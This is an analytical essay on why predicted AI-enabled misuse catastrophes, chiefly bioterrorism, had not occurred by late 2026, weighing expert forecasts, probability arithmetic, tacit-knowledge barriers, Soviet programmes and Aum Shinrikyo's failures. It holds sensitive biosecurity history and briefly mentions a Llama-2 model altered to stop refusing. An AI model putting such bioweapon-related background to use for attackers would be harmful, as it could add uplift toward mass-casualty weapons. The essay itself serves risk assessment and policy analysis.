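# Why predicted AI misuse catastrophes have not occurred: the rival explanations and how to test them

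## The warnings, the record so far and the rival explanations

An AI misuse catastrophe is mass death, or harm on a comparable scale, that people cause deliberately with material help from AI. Since 2023, researchers, AI companies and government officials have warned that such catastrophes are becoming more likely, above all through biological weapons. The warnings are mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot in ordinary language. As of December 2026, there is no public record of such a catastrophe, though smaller misuse, especially in hacking and fraud, is well documented.

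People draw opposite lessons from the absence of the predicted catastrophes. If the warnings underestimated how hard such attacks are to carry out, companies and governments may be paying for protection against something that was never likely. If protective measures held attackers back, removing them would be a serious mistake. The dangerous capability may also have arrived only recently, which would make the lack of catastrophes since 2023 weak evidence about the years ahead.

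### Basic concepts

Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful or dual-use task with AI than with the internet and other ordinary resources. Dual-use work, such as much research on viruses, can serve good or harmful ends. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who already has the textbook. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, applies the word to real cases, where it means how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it.

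Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. They also run classifiers, which are separate systems that screen requests or answers and block those judged dangerous. They monitor accounts and ban some of them. Other safeguards lie outside AI, such as the checks some companies make before selling custom DNA.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how people use it, so most of the safeguards a company can apply to its own service are unavailable.

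### The main warnings

One early warning came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 2023. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described an exercise in which three small groups of non-scientists had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and gave guidance on how people obtain such agents. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".

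That conclusion is conditional. Soice and colleagues judged that none of the four viruses was especially likely to work for deliberately starting a pandemic, and they wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably walk a non-expert through the process. They attributed this more to the shortage of publicly known suitable agents than to the chatbots' limits. The evidence was thin either way, because no group worked with search engines alone and the exercise therefore could not measure uplift. Soice and colleagues themselves called it qualitative.

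Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a timeframe the following month in the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), submitted for a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 25 July. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply the harder and less public steps of a biological attack. Models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw a substantial risk that, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". He wrote that this could greatly widen the range of people with the technical capability for a large-scale biological attack.

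The proviso is missing from the spoken version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, where Amodei went straight on to AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Press coverage shortened the message further. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, he feared that AI could be used to create bioweapons "in as little as two years". A newspaper reader could easily have taken this for a forecast of attacks by 2025.

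In October 2023 the concern moved to open-weight models. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people, from complete novices to graduate students in biology, to pose openly as bioterrorists. They questioned Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights, and a version that others had altered to stop it refusing. The original almost always declined overtly malicious requests, and the altered version nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours no participant had enough information to succeed, though one came very close. Gopal and colleagues argued only that a model makes it much quicker for a layperson to see what is feasible, not that the information was unobtainable elsewhere. Their prediction was about "future, more capable" models, and they gave no year.

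Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models were already providing substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

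He was more careful about predicting actual attacks. He would "bet against" one coming the instant it became widely possible, but he saw a serious risk of a major attack when the chances were added up over millions of people and a few years.

Such warnings have continued. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), Peter Bergen dismissed the fears that followed 9/11 as hype, because terrorists in those years managed only crude weapons of low lethality. He still expects AI and synthetic biology to let terrorists create pathogens, partly because the alarm now comes from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. That is a fairly weak reason, since those leaders have an interest in how powerful their products seem.

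### What a quiet record can contradict

These warnings mix three kinds of claim. A capability claim is that AI could help someone carry out an attack. Researchers can test it by studying models and the people who use them, but counting attacks is a poor test because an ability may go unused. A risk claim is that a catastrophe is becoming more probable. Years without a catastrophe are some evidence against it, and that evidence is stronger the larger the claimed risk and the longer it has existed. A dated forecast is that an attack will happen by a certain time, and it is wrong if none has happened by then.

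None of the four main warnings forecast an attack by a particular date. Soice and colleagues and Gopal and colleagues made claims about the capabilities of future models. In his testimony, Amodei predicted when models would reach a certain capability if nobody built adequate guardrails. The window he gave, July 2025 to July 2026, has closed, so it is fair to ask whether models reached that capability, but the absence of an attack does not settle the question. His essay adds a claim about risk, which applies from the time the capability becomes widespread.

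This is a little too generous to the people who gave the warnings. In the same testimony, Amodei wrote of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security over the next 2 to 3 years", and a senator who took that seriously in 2023 would probably have expected something worse by the end of 2026 than what has happened. That gap needs an explanation, even if no one's formal prediction has failed.

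### The record to December 2026

The warnings concern catastrophes of different sizes. Amodei's essay describes casualties potentially in the millions. Gopal and colleagues, who wanted a liability law for AI developers, suggested a threshold of some fraction of the deaths or economic damage of Covid-19. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers global catastrophe and even human extinction, and its *Catastrophic AI misuse* covers misuse by countries as well as by groups and individuals. A reasonable minimum is a thousand deaths from one deliberate attack, or comparable economic damage, which is far below what most of these writers feared. A state's use of a weapon of mass destruction that it had developed with AI would count, but armies' everyday use of AI in war would not, because the warnings were not about that.

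No publicly recorded event meets even that minimum. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from early 2026, says AI-enabled biological attacks "haven't happened yet", and no public report since then has shown otherwise. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, also spoke of a future risk. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could "change the stakes" on such weapons.

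There has been a good deal of AI misuse below the threshold for a catastrophe. Anthropic's investigators described operations they disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude. Some of the hackers attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Extremists use chatbots too. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

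The five biological cases in Anthropic's report are harder to interpret. All five involved scientists, as Gounder (2026) noted in *Anthropic report*. Anthropic blocked the work but could not determine whether its purpose was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Each case may have been a weapons project or ordinary research.

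The public record is fairly reliable on whether a catastrophe has occurred, but it contains little about how many people have tried to cause one. Security services keep some foiled plots secret, each company sees only its own users, and no developer can watch what people do with a downloaded model. An attack that killed thousands could hardly stay hidden, although investigators might fail to recognise an outbreak as deliberate, or miss the part AI played in it.

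### The attack chain

An attacker has to get through a series of steps, and failure at any one of them prevents the catastrophe. This makes the expected number of catastrophes a product:

*catastrophes per year = people who want mass harm × share of them who attempt it with AI that year × chance of getting usable help × chance of producing a weapon × chance of delivering it effectively × chance that nobody stops them*

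Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The numbers below are invented, purely to show how the arithmetic behaves.

| Factor | Invented value | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who want mass harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who attempt it with AI in a year | 5% | 50 |
| Chance of getting usable help | 20% | 10 |
| Chance of producing a weapon | 5% | 0.5 |
| Chance of delivering it effectively | 20% | 0.1 |
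| Chance that nobody stops them | 50% | 0.05 |

The result is 0.05 catastrophes a year, or one every twenty years on average. If the chance of getting usable help were 0.2% instead of 20%, and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 0.0005, or one every 2,000 years. Cutting the share who attempt it from 5% to 0.05% would give the same total, so we can't tell from the total which factor was small. The total can also be low without any single factor being tiny. Halving all six would divide the original total by 64, to about one catastrophe in 1,280 years.

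The product also shows how AI can provide real uplift even though no catastrophe has occurred. If AI tripled the chance of success, the top of Amodei's rough range, an annual total of 0.0005 would rise to 0.0015. That is an increase from about one catastrophe in 2,000 years to one in 670, which almost nobody would notice.

The factors are not independent. Amodei argues that the wish to kill on a large scale and the ability to do so may be negatively correlated, since a trained virologist tends to have a career and a lot to lose. The model should therefore use the chance that people who want mass harm could produce a weapon. Most of these people are unskilled, and Amodei fears that AI will raise the chance for them in particular. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed by Transformer, however, were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. A more careful model would add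 up separate chains, one for a large group with little skill and one for a very small, highly skilled group.

### Where the rival explanations fit

One explanation is that the warnings overlooked practical barriers that kept the chances of producing and delivering a weapon very low, whatever a chatbot could explain. Much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly. Delivery can also fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin, but released it so ineffectively on the Tokyo subway in 1995 that it killed 14 people when it might have killed hundreds or more.

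Another explanation is that few people want to cause mass death. Amodei considers a similar point the best objection to his own view. He writes that bad actors may have little propensity to use what the models offer, though he thinks this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". A related view is that enough such people exist, but criminals and terrorists adopt new technology slowly, so only a small share attempt it with AI for now. Only the second view implies that attempts will rise as slow adopters catch up.

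Two further explanations concern an attacker's chance of getting usable help from AI. The first is that safeguards worked: models refused, classifiers blocked what got past the refusals, and companies banned suspicious users. (Safeguards outside AI act at later stages. DNA screening makes a weapon harder to produce, and police work makes it more likely that someone stops the attacker.) The second explanation is that models did not yet have dangerous capabilities for most of the period, so they could offer too little help even to someone they did not refuse.

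The prevention paradox occurs when successful prevention makes the original warning look mistaken. This explanation has no factor of its own. It requires that safeguards or other precautions kept some factor small, and that people took those precautions because of the warnings.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and one can make another hard to assess. If only a handful of people have ever tried to use AI for mass killing, safeguards have faced very few determined attackers, so their apparent success so far is weak evidence of how well they would work against many.

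## How much the absence of a catastrophe shows

The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 needs a special explanation only if one was likely in that time. Most people who warned of a catastrophe never said how likely they thought it was. Specialists who have estimated the biological risk have mostly given low figures, and if those are roughly right, a few years without a catastrophe is the normal outcome.

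### The Forecasting Research Institute study

The most useful numbers come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how their answer would change if large language models (LLMs) passed particular tests by early 2026.

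The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. A risk of 1.5% a year means one such epidemic every 67 years on average, so someone who believes that AI multiplies the risk by five could still expect decades without one. The added risk is still serious, because an extra 1.2 percentage points a year for an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people comes to at least 1,200 deaths a year on average.

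The Institute also asked about safeguards, using a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to produce live influenza virus. The median expert forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when experts assumed that companies kept the most advanced models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse), and that major economies made sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. These are opinions about hypothetical measures, so they are not evidence that the safeguards companies actually use have worked.

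The Institute's event also differs from an AI misuse catastrophe. It excludes an attack that kills 5,000 people and anything that is not an epidemic. But it doesn't require that AI played a part or that anyone meant harm, since the Institute's definition of "human-caused" in a later survey included laboratory accidents. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is therefore closer to a forecast of AI's contribution than either number alone.

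### What three quiet years can rule out

If the annual probability of a catastrophe is a constant *p*, the chance of three years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)³. The warnings go back slightly more than three years, to mid-2023, but the extra months make little difference.

| Annual probability | Chance of three quiet years | How many times likelier the quiet is at 0.3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 99.1% | 1 |
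| 1.5% | 95.6% | 1.04 |
| 15% | 61.4% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 34.3% | 2.9 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of three quiet years at 0.3% divided by their probability at the other figure. Those quiet years should change someone's odds between the two figures by this factor. A person who began by thinking 0.3% and 1.5% equally plausible should now favour 0.3% by only 50.9 to 49.1, and it would take about 91 quiet years to shift those odds threefold. Three quiet years are enough to shift the odds between 0.3% and 30% by nearly that much. Someone who began evenly split between those two should now give the higher figure only a 26% chance of being right.

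The row for 15% is included because the Institute's definition is narrow. The probability of any deliberate attack that kills at least a thousand people, by any means, would be higher than 1.5%, but nobody in the survey estimated it. Even if it were ten times higher, at 15%, three years without such an attack would be more likely than not.

By the same arithmetic, the absence of a catastrophe is very poor evidence about whether safeguards work. On the experts' figures, the chance of three years without a catastrophe was 98.8% with the safeguards in place and 96.3% without them. A company that cites the lack of catastrophes as proof that its safeguards work is relying on a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

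Another approach is to find the highest annual probability of catastrophe, *p*, that would still leave a one-in-twenty chance of three quiet years. Solving (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives about 63%, which is the 95% upper bound. There are plenty of other reasons to reject a value that high, but the absence of catastrophes since 2023 can't rule out any lower value at that standard. Getting the bound down to 1.5% would take nearly 200 quiet years. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments, which is unsurprising given how little such a short record can show.

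Survivorship also complicates the inference, but only for the very largest disasters. People can look back only on a history that they survived, so they would find no human extinction in their past however large the risk had been. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people, or even 100 million, would leave billions to record it, so the effect is negligible for catastrophes of that size and the arithmetic above still applies.

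### Exposure time

Exposure time is the period in which a catastrophe of the predicted kind was possible. It begins when AI gains the necessary capability, which may be well after the warning. If AI first became able to give dangerous help in 2025, the absence of a catastrophe in 2023 and 2024 is evidence about how often catastrophes happen without such help, but not about the effect of the help. Those two years, like the decades before chatbots, would not count as exposure time.

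The Institute's study provides one possible starting date, April 2025. Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Over the roughly 20 months from then to December 2026, an annual risk of 30% leaves a 55% chance of no catastrophe, compared with 34% over three years. The evidence against the 30% forecast therefore falls from a factor of 2.9 to 1.8, and the upper bound on the annual risk rises to 83%.

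Even 20 months may overstate the period of exposure, because making a virus takes months of laboratory work and an attacker has other preparations to make. If the whole project took a year, someone who began on the day o3 reached that level could not have attacked before April 2026, which leaves eight months of exposure. At an annual risk of 30%, the chance of no catastrophe in eight months would be 79%.

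A test score may also be the wrong way to date the start of exposure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which novices with access to models from summer 2025 did no better at core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. If practical help for beginners is the capability that matters, exposure probably began after April 2025, and may not have begun at all.

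That trial moved forecasts more than the absence of a catastrophe could have. Parry and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the chance of an outbreak in 2028 causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after the results, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5% has an average forecast of 0.90%, and three years without such an outbreak should lower it to 0.89%.

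Exposure time becomes an excuse when someone moves its starting date forward after each year without a catastrophe, because that person can never be shown to be wrong. Naming the test before any model has passed it, as the Institute did, and counting from the date one passes prevents this. By that rule, exposure time began in spring 2025, and anyone who wants a later date needs a reason other than the absence of a catastrophe.

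### Higher forecasts, and warnings without numbers

The forecasts behind the Institute's medians varied widely. When Parry and colleagues first questioned their 77 forecasters, before the trial's results were known, a quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower and another quarter were 1% or higher, at least 200 times as high. Still, even a risk of 1% a year gives a 97% chance of three years without a catastrophe, so most of these forecasters would have expected none.

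*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group at 0.15% a year. The estimate rises to 1.0% if AI both teaches laboratory skills and helps to plan the attack, with no new protective measures. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Even at 13% a year, the chance of three years without such an epidemic would be about two in three. Righetti thought such an epidemic might kill 2.5 million people, so his 1.0% estimate came to 14,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 2,000 at the baseline. Here too, a forecaster can be alarmed by these numbers and still expect most years to pass without an attack.

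Some specialists give higher numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical countermeasures. Spread evenly, that is about 2% a year, and only one of the five years has passed. The category also covers much more than terrorism, including autonomous weapons, and losses above $100 billion count as catastrophic even if nobody dies. The figures are averages, which a few very high answers can raise, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

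A forecast can depend more on how the event is defined than on which expert is asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. Most respondents expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and they ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The 62% figure is therefore a bad guide to how many bioterrorist attacks these experts expected by now.

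Forecasters were already giving low probabilities of catastrophe before the predicted attacks failed to appear, which counts against the suspicion that the low numbers were made up afterwards. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts from a tournament held in 2022, before the warnings about chatbots. The median biosecurity expert gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens this century, and the median superforecaster gave 0.8%. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the 2025 study, because they concern a far larger disaster.

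The sceptic has a better case against the public rhetoric. Amodei put no figure on the "grave threats" in his Senate testimony, and few readers would have taken the phrase to mean something like a 1.5% chance a year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was still giving warnings without figures when it told readers that "the better the models get, the more likely unthinkable things will happen". No number of years without a catastrophe could contradict that claim. Writing on terrorism has long drawn the same complaint, and Righetti quotes a 2012 description of its forecasts as "rather vague and imprecise predictions".

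Specialists who put numbers on their warnings sometimes gave high probabilities. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti also cites, experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, or about 13% a year. It would therefore be unreasonable to assume that everyone who warns of a catastrophe privately has a tiny probability in mind.

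When a warning gave no number, it is fairer to assign a probability to each thing it could have meant, and update those probabilities over time, than to let the forecaster claim a low number afterwards or let a critic choose the highest number the words allow. Suppose a listener in 2023 thought a "grave" risk was equally likely to mean 30% a year or 1.5% a year, and assumed that one of these figures was true. After three years without a catastrophe, the listener should give the 30% figure a 26% chance of being the true one, or 36% if exposure began in April 2025. The listener should therefore trust the higher figure less, but not dismiss it.

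A low probability also has to be explained. Righetti thinks that tens of thousands of people could already engineer a virus and avoid being stopped, but he assumes that very few of them would try, so his baseline is low. Someone who attributed the low probability to the difficulty of the laboratory work would disagree with him about what better AI will change.

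## The view that the warnings overlooked practical barriers

Alarm about biological terrorism is much older than chatbots, and the earlier predictions did badly. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior public figures expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. In 2008 a US commission predicted an attack with such a weapon, most likely a biological one, by 2013, but no mass-casualty biological attack occurred. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) explains the reasoning behind the commission's prediction, which was that science had made once-sophisticated experiments simpler and that dangerous organisms are common in nature.

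Sceptics think these forecasters counted materials, equipment and published information but left out the skill needed to use them. If the AI warnings repeat this mistake, they rest on a bad threat model, meaning a wrong account of who could attack and how. A chatbot mainly supplies information, which sceptics think was never the main obstacle to an attack.

The sceptics object to conclusions like the one drawn from a stunt in early 2023. Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, brought the White House a container of a dozen easily available ingredients that Claude had recommended for starting a pandemic. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, took this as confirmation that anyone with an internet connection could conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. The stunt confirmed only that someone could collect the ingredients.

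### Tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the most detailed case for the sceptical view. She and her colleague Kathleen Vogel interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the US and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success also depends on how people organise and manage the work.

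Her account of tacit knowledge draws on the sociologist Harry Collins. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of her 2014 book, explain that tacit knowledge includes two kinds of skill. People could put the first kind into words, but they notice what needs saying only when they work with someone face to face. The second kind is too complex to describe, or rests on habits that people don't know they have, and a newcomer learns it only by working for a long time beside people who have it.

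Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave an example from physics in a 2024 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported such high measurements of sapphire quality that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. The test involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting scientist showed a British laboratory that the trick was to use grease from human skin instead of animal fat. Even then, the British scientists needed about a year to match the results. Reading more papers before the visit would not have helped them, and a chatbot trained on those papers would have lacked the same knowledge.

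Biology makes the problem worse because living things vary and respond to small changes in their surroundings. Vogel studied a laboratory in New York that made poliovirus in the early 2000s. The experiment depended on a manual step that looked routine but that some members of the laboratory did much better than others. Outsiders still saw the experiment as proof that anyone could repeat it with published information and commercial supplies. A researcher from Belgium spent about a year there learning the step but could not make it work back home, and his hosts suspected that a difference in the water was the reason.

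Skill with one organism also transfers poorly to another, so a group that fails with its first choice and switches can't use much of what it learned.

Vogel argues more broadly that analysts should study the people and workplaces behind a weapon as well as the technology. Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* applies this approach to the fear that Soviet specialists would sell their skills abroad. Analysts who took the same approach to AI would ask what a particular group could do with it, given the skills and equipment the group already has.

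### What state programmes found difficult

Governments struggled to develop biological weapons even with money, staff and legal protection. American weapons scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they understood their agents well enough to use them as weapons. After almost three decades, the United States had a complete system for research, production and testing, but no biological weapon that suited its military doctrine. The Soviet institute Vector opened in the 1970s with leading virologists, who spent its first five years learning weapons work even with experienced people from another facility there to teach them.

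The case most relevant to chatbots is a transfer between two Soviet institutes. The first had developed an anthrax weapon and sent the second a sample and 400 pages of documents. The second institute tried for two years to reproduce the weapon and failed. It then brought in the original developers, but the work took another three years and produced a different weapon from the one it had set out to copy.

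These professionals had far better instructions than a terrorist could expect from a chatbot. The developers were also there to answer questions, as a chatbot could, but the work still wasn't quick.

Secrecy added to the difficulty. Members of a covert programme cannot talk freely, so someone who is stuck may never meet the colleague who knows the answer. Leaders also tend to promote people they trust over people who know the subject. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

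The weakness in this evidence is that armies want more from a weapon than terrorists do. Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, admired the book but complained that it never defines success. An army needs precise targeting, predictable effects and safety for its own troops, none of which is necessary for someone who only wants to kill many people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet the book dates large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon to the late 1980s, so by the army's standard the programme was still failing years after the leak had come close to causing a catastrophe.

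Hymans is right that a usable military weapon is the wrong benchmark, but the Sverdlovsk leak doesn't show what terrorists could do. It came from a large state facility with trained staff, and the smaller programmes in the book could not reach even that stage. Hymans himself called the lone terrorist who makes such a weapon in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best test of the argument outside government is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo. The main study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on the accounts of senior members. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, describes the study's findings on the cult's biological programme in detail.

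Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled around two dozen properties, and its leaders were willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, had predicted an apocalypse for years, and after the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election he decided to cause one himself.

The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it produced 450 metric tons of liquid. Mice exposed to the liquid showed no ill effects, but the cult still sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. A cult member who fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned also showed no sign of poisoning.

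Later in 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. Aum took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its laboratories. It resumed work in 1992, this time with anthrax, and sprayed tons of material in Tokyo the following year, again without harming anyone as far as investigators could tell. Its strain was one used to make vaccines. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

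Rosenau (2001) notes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that the cult failed despite "impressive resources, dedicated personnel, and high motivation". Bleek thinks that it probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, it would have had trouble growing it, keeping its own members safe and dispersing it. He calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it.

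Aum's chemical programme went better than its biological one. Its chief biologist had trained as a virologist and lacked practical experience with bacteria, whereas its chief scientist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, according to a US Senate staff report archived by the Federation of American Scientists. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum made sarin and used it in 1994 against judges in Matsumoto. The wind shifted, and according to Fox News' *Study* the judges survived but eight people in a nearby apartment building died.

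For its attack in Tokyo the following year, the cult had planned to spread the sarin through the air, but its members instead punctured plastic bags of it with umbrella tips and let the liquid leak onto the train floors. The attack killed 14 people, far fewer than the original plan might have, and Transformer reports that it severely injured another 50.

Aum's failures with biological weapons show that money and determination are not enough, but a single, very strange cult can't show how a more careful group would have done. Bleek attributes the failures as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the work, and he warns that later groups may be less inept. Danzig was struck by how often Aum returned to biological weapons after failing, and he compared the situation to Russian roulette. The evidence therefore supports a more cautious conclusion than Asahara's, who came to believe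 that American talk of easy bioterrorism was a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### The barriers from materials to delivery

Bleek considers obtaining a dangerous agent the greatest hurdle. Aum avoided buying from legitimate collections because it feared that investigators would trace the purchase. Custom DNA has since opened another route. In 2017 scientists built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to people, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Screening DNA orders is meant to close that route. The scientists' success shows that the materials were available, but it gives little evidence about whether a novice could have used them.

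Some biological agents are harder to make than others. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) adapts a table from the US National Academies that rates the barrier to making a known virus as medium, and the barrier to making a known bacterium or an entirely new pathogen as high. Aum and the Soviet institutes that failed to pass on the anthrax weapon both worked with bacteria, so anyone judging by their troubles may overestimate how hard it is to make the viruses that dominate the AI warnings. Peppin and colleagues also cite estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for this kind of work. They find that number reassuring, but Righetti, whose forecast starts from a similar number, considers it a reason for concern.

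An agent also has to survive storage and release. When conditions change, living organisms can die or change too, a problem that makers of chemical and nuclear weapons mostly don't have. When asked on the podcast Hear This Idea what new technology would worry her, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley chose one that would make agents behave predictably in the open air.

Even when Aum's poison worked, the group failed to deliver it effectively. Delivery is less of a barrier for a contagious disease, because infected people spread it. Aum's agents were not contagious, so its dispersal failures are good evidence about chemical attacks but weak evidence about the pandemics that Soice and colleagues had in mind. Designing a worse pandemic would be difficult for a different reason. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina points out that viruses tend to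 be very lethal or very contagious but not both, and that getting around this is hard, though not impossible.

Attackers have to do all of this in secret. Aum shelved its programmes several times because it feared the Japanese police, even though they were remarkably lax. A larger group can bring together more kinds of skill, but it also has more people who might talk or make a mistake. Someone working alone avoids that risk but has to master every step. A chatbot might ease this trade-off by providing some of the skills that colleagues would otherwise bring, which is one reason the warnings concentrate on lone attackers.

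### The case against the AI warnings

Peppin and colleagues applied these points to AI at the end of 2024. They reviewed the published tests of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks and found the evidence limited. Besides the MIT class exercise, they covered three studies. The research organisation RAND gave 45 people either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and the plans of those with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. OpenAI's study of 100 people found no statistically significant gain either. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail for anyone to assess that result. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on all three studies.

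Peppin and colleagues' larger complaint was that all this testing concerned an early step. Someone with a good plan still has to make the biological agent and release it, and they knew of no experiment that had measured whether better information helped people succeed at those later stages. They asked for "whole-chain" analysis and concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

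That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but it was weaker evidence of safety than it may sound. A study of 45 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that chatbots gave no help. The lack of experiments on later steps also left the sceptics without proof that help with planning would be wasted. And the models in those studies are now several generations old. (Peppin worked for the research arm of Cohere, an AI company, so this side of the argument has commercial interests too.)

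Sceptics still point to practical barriers, even though models are now much better. Jetelina, writing in September 2026, accepts that AI speeds up reading, design and the planning of experiments, but says physical laboratory work will remain necessary "for the foreseeable future". She thinks the biological cases Anthropic reported that year involved faster access to knowledge but did not remove the need for that work.

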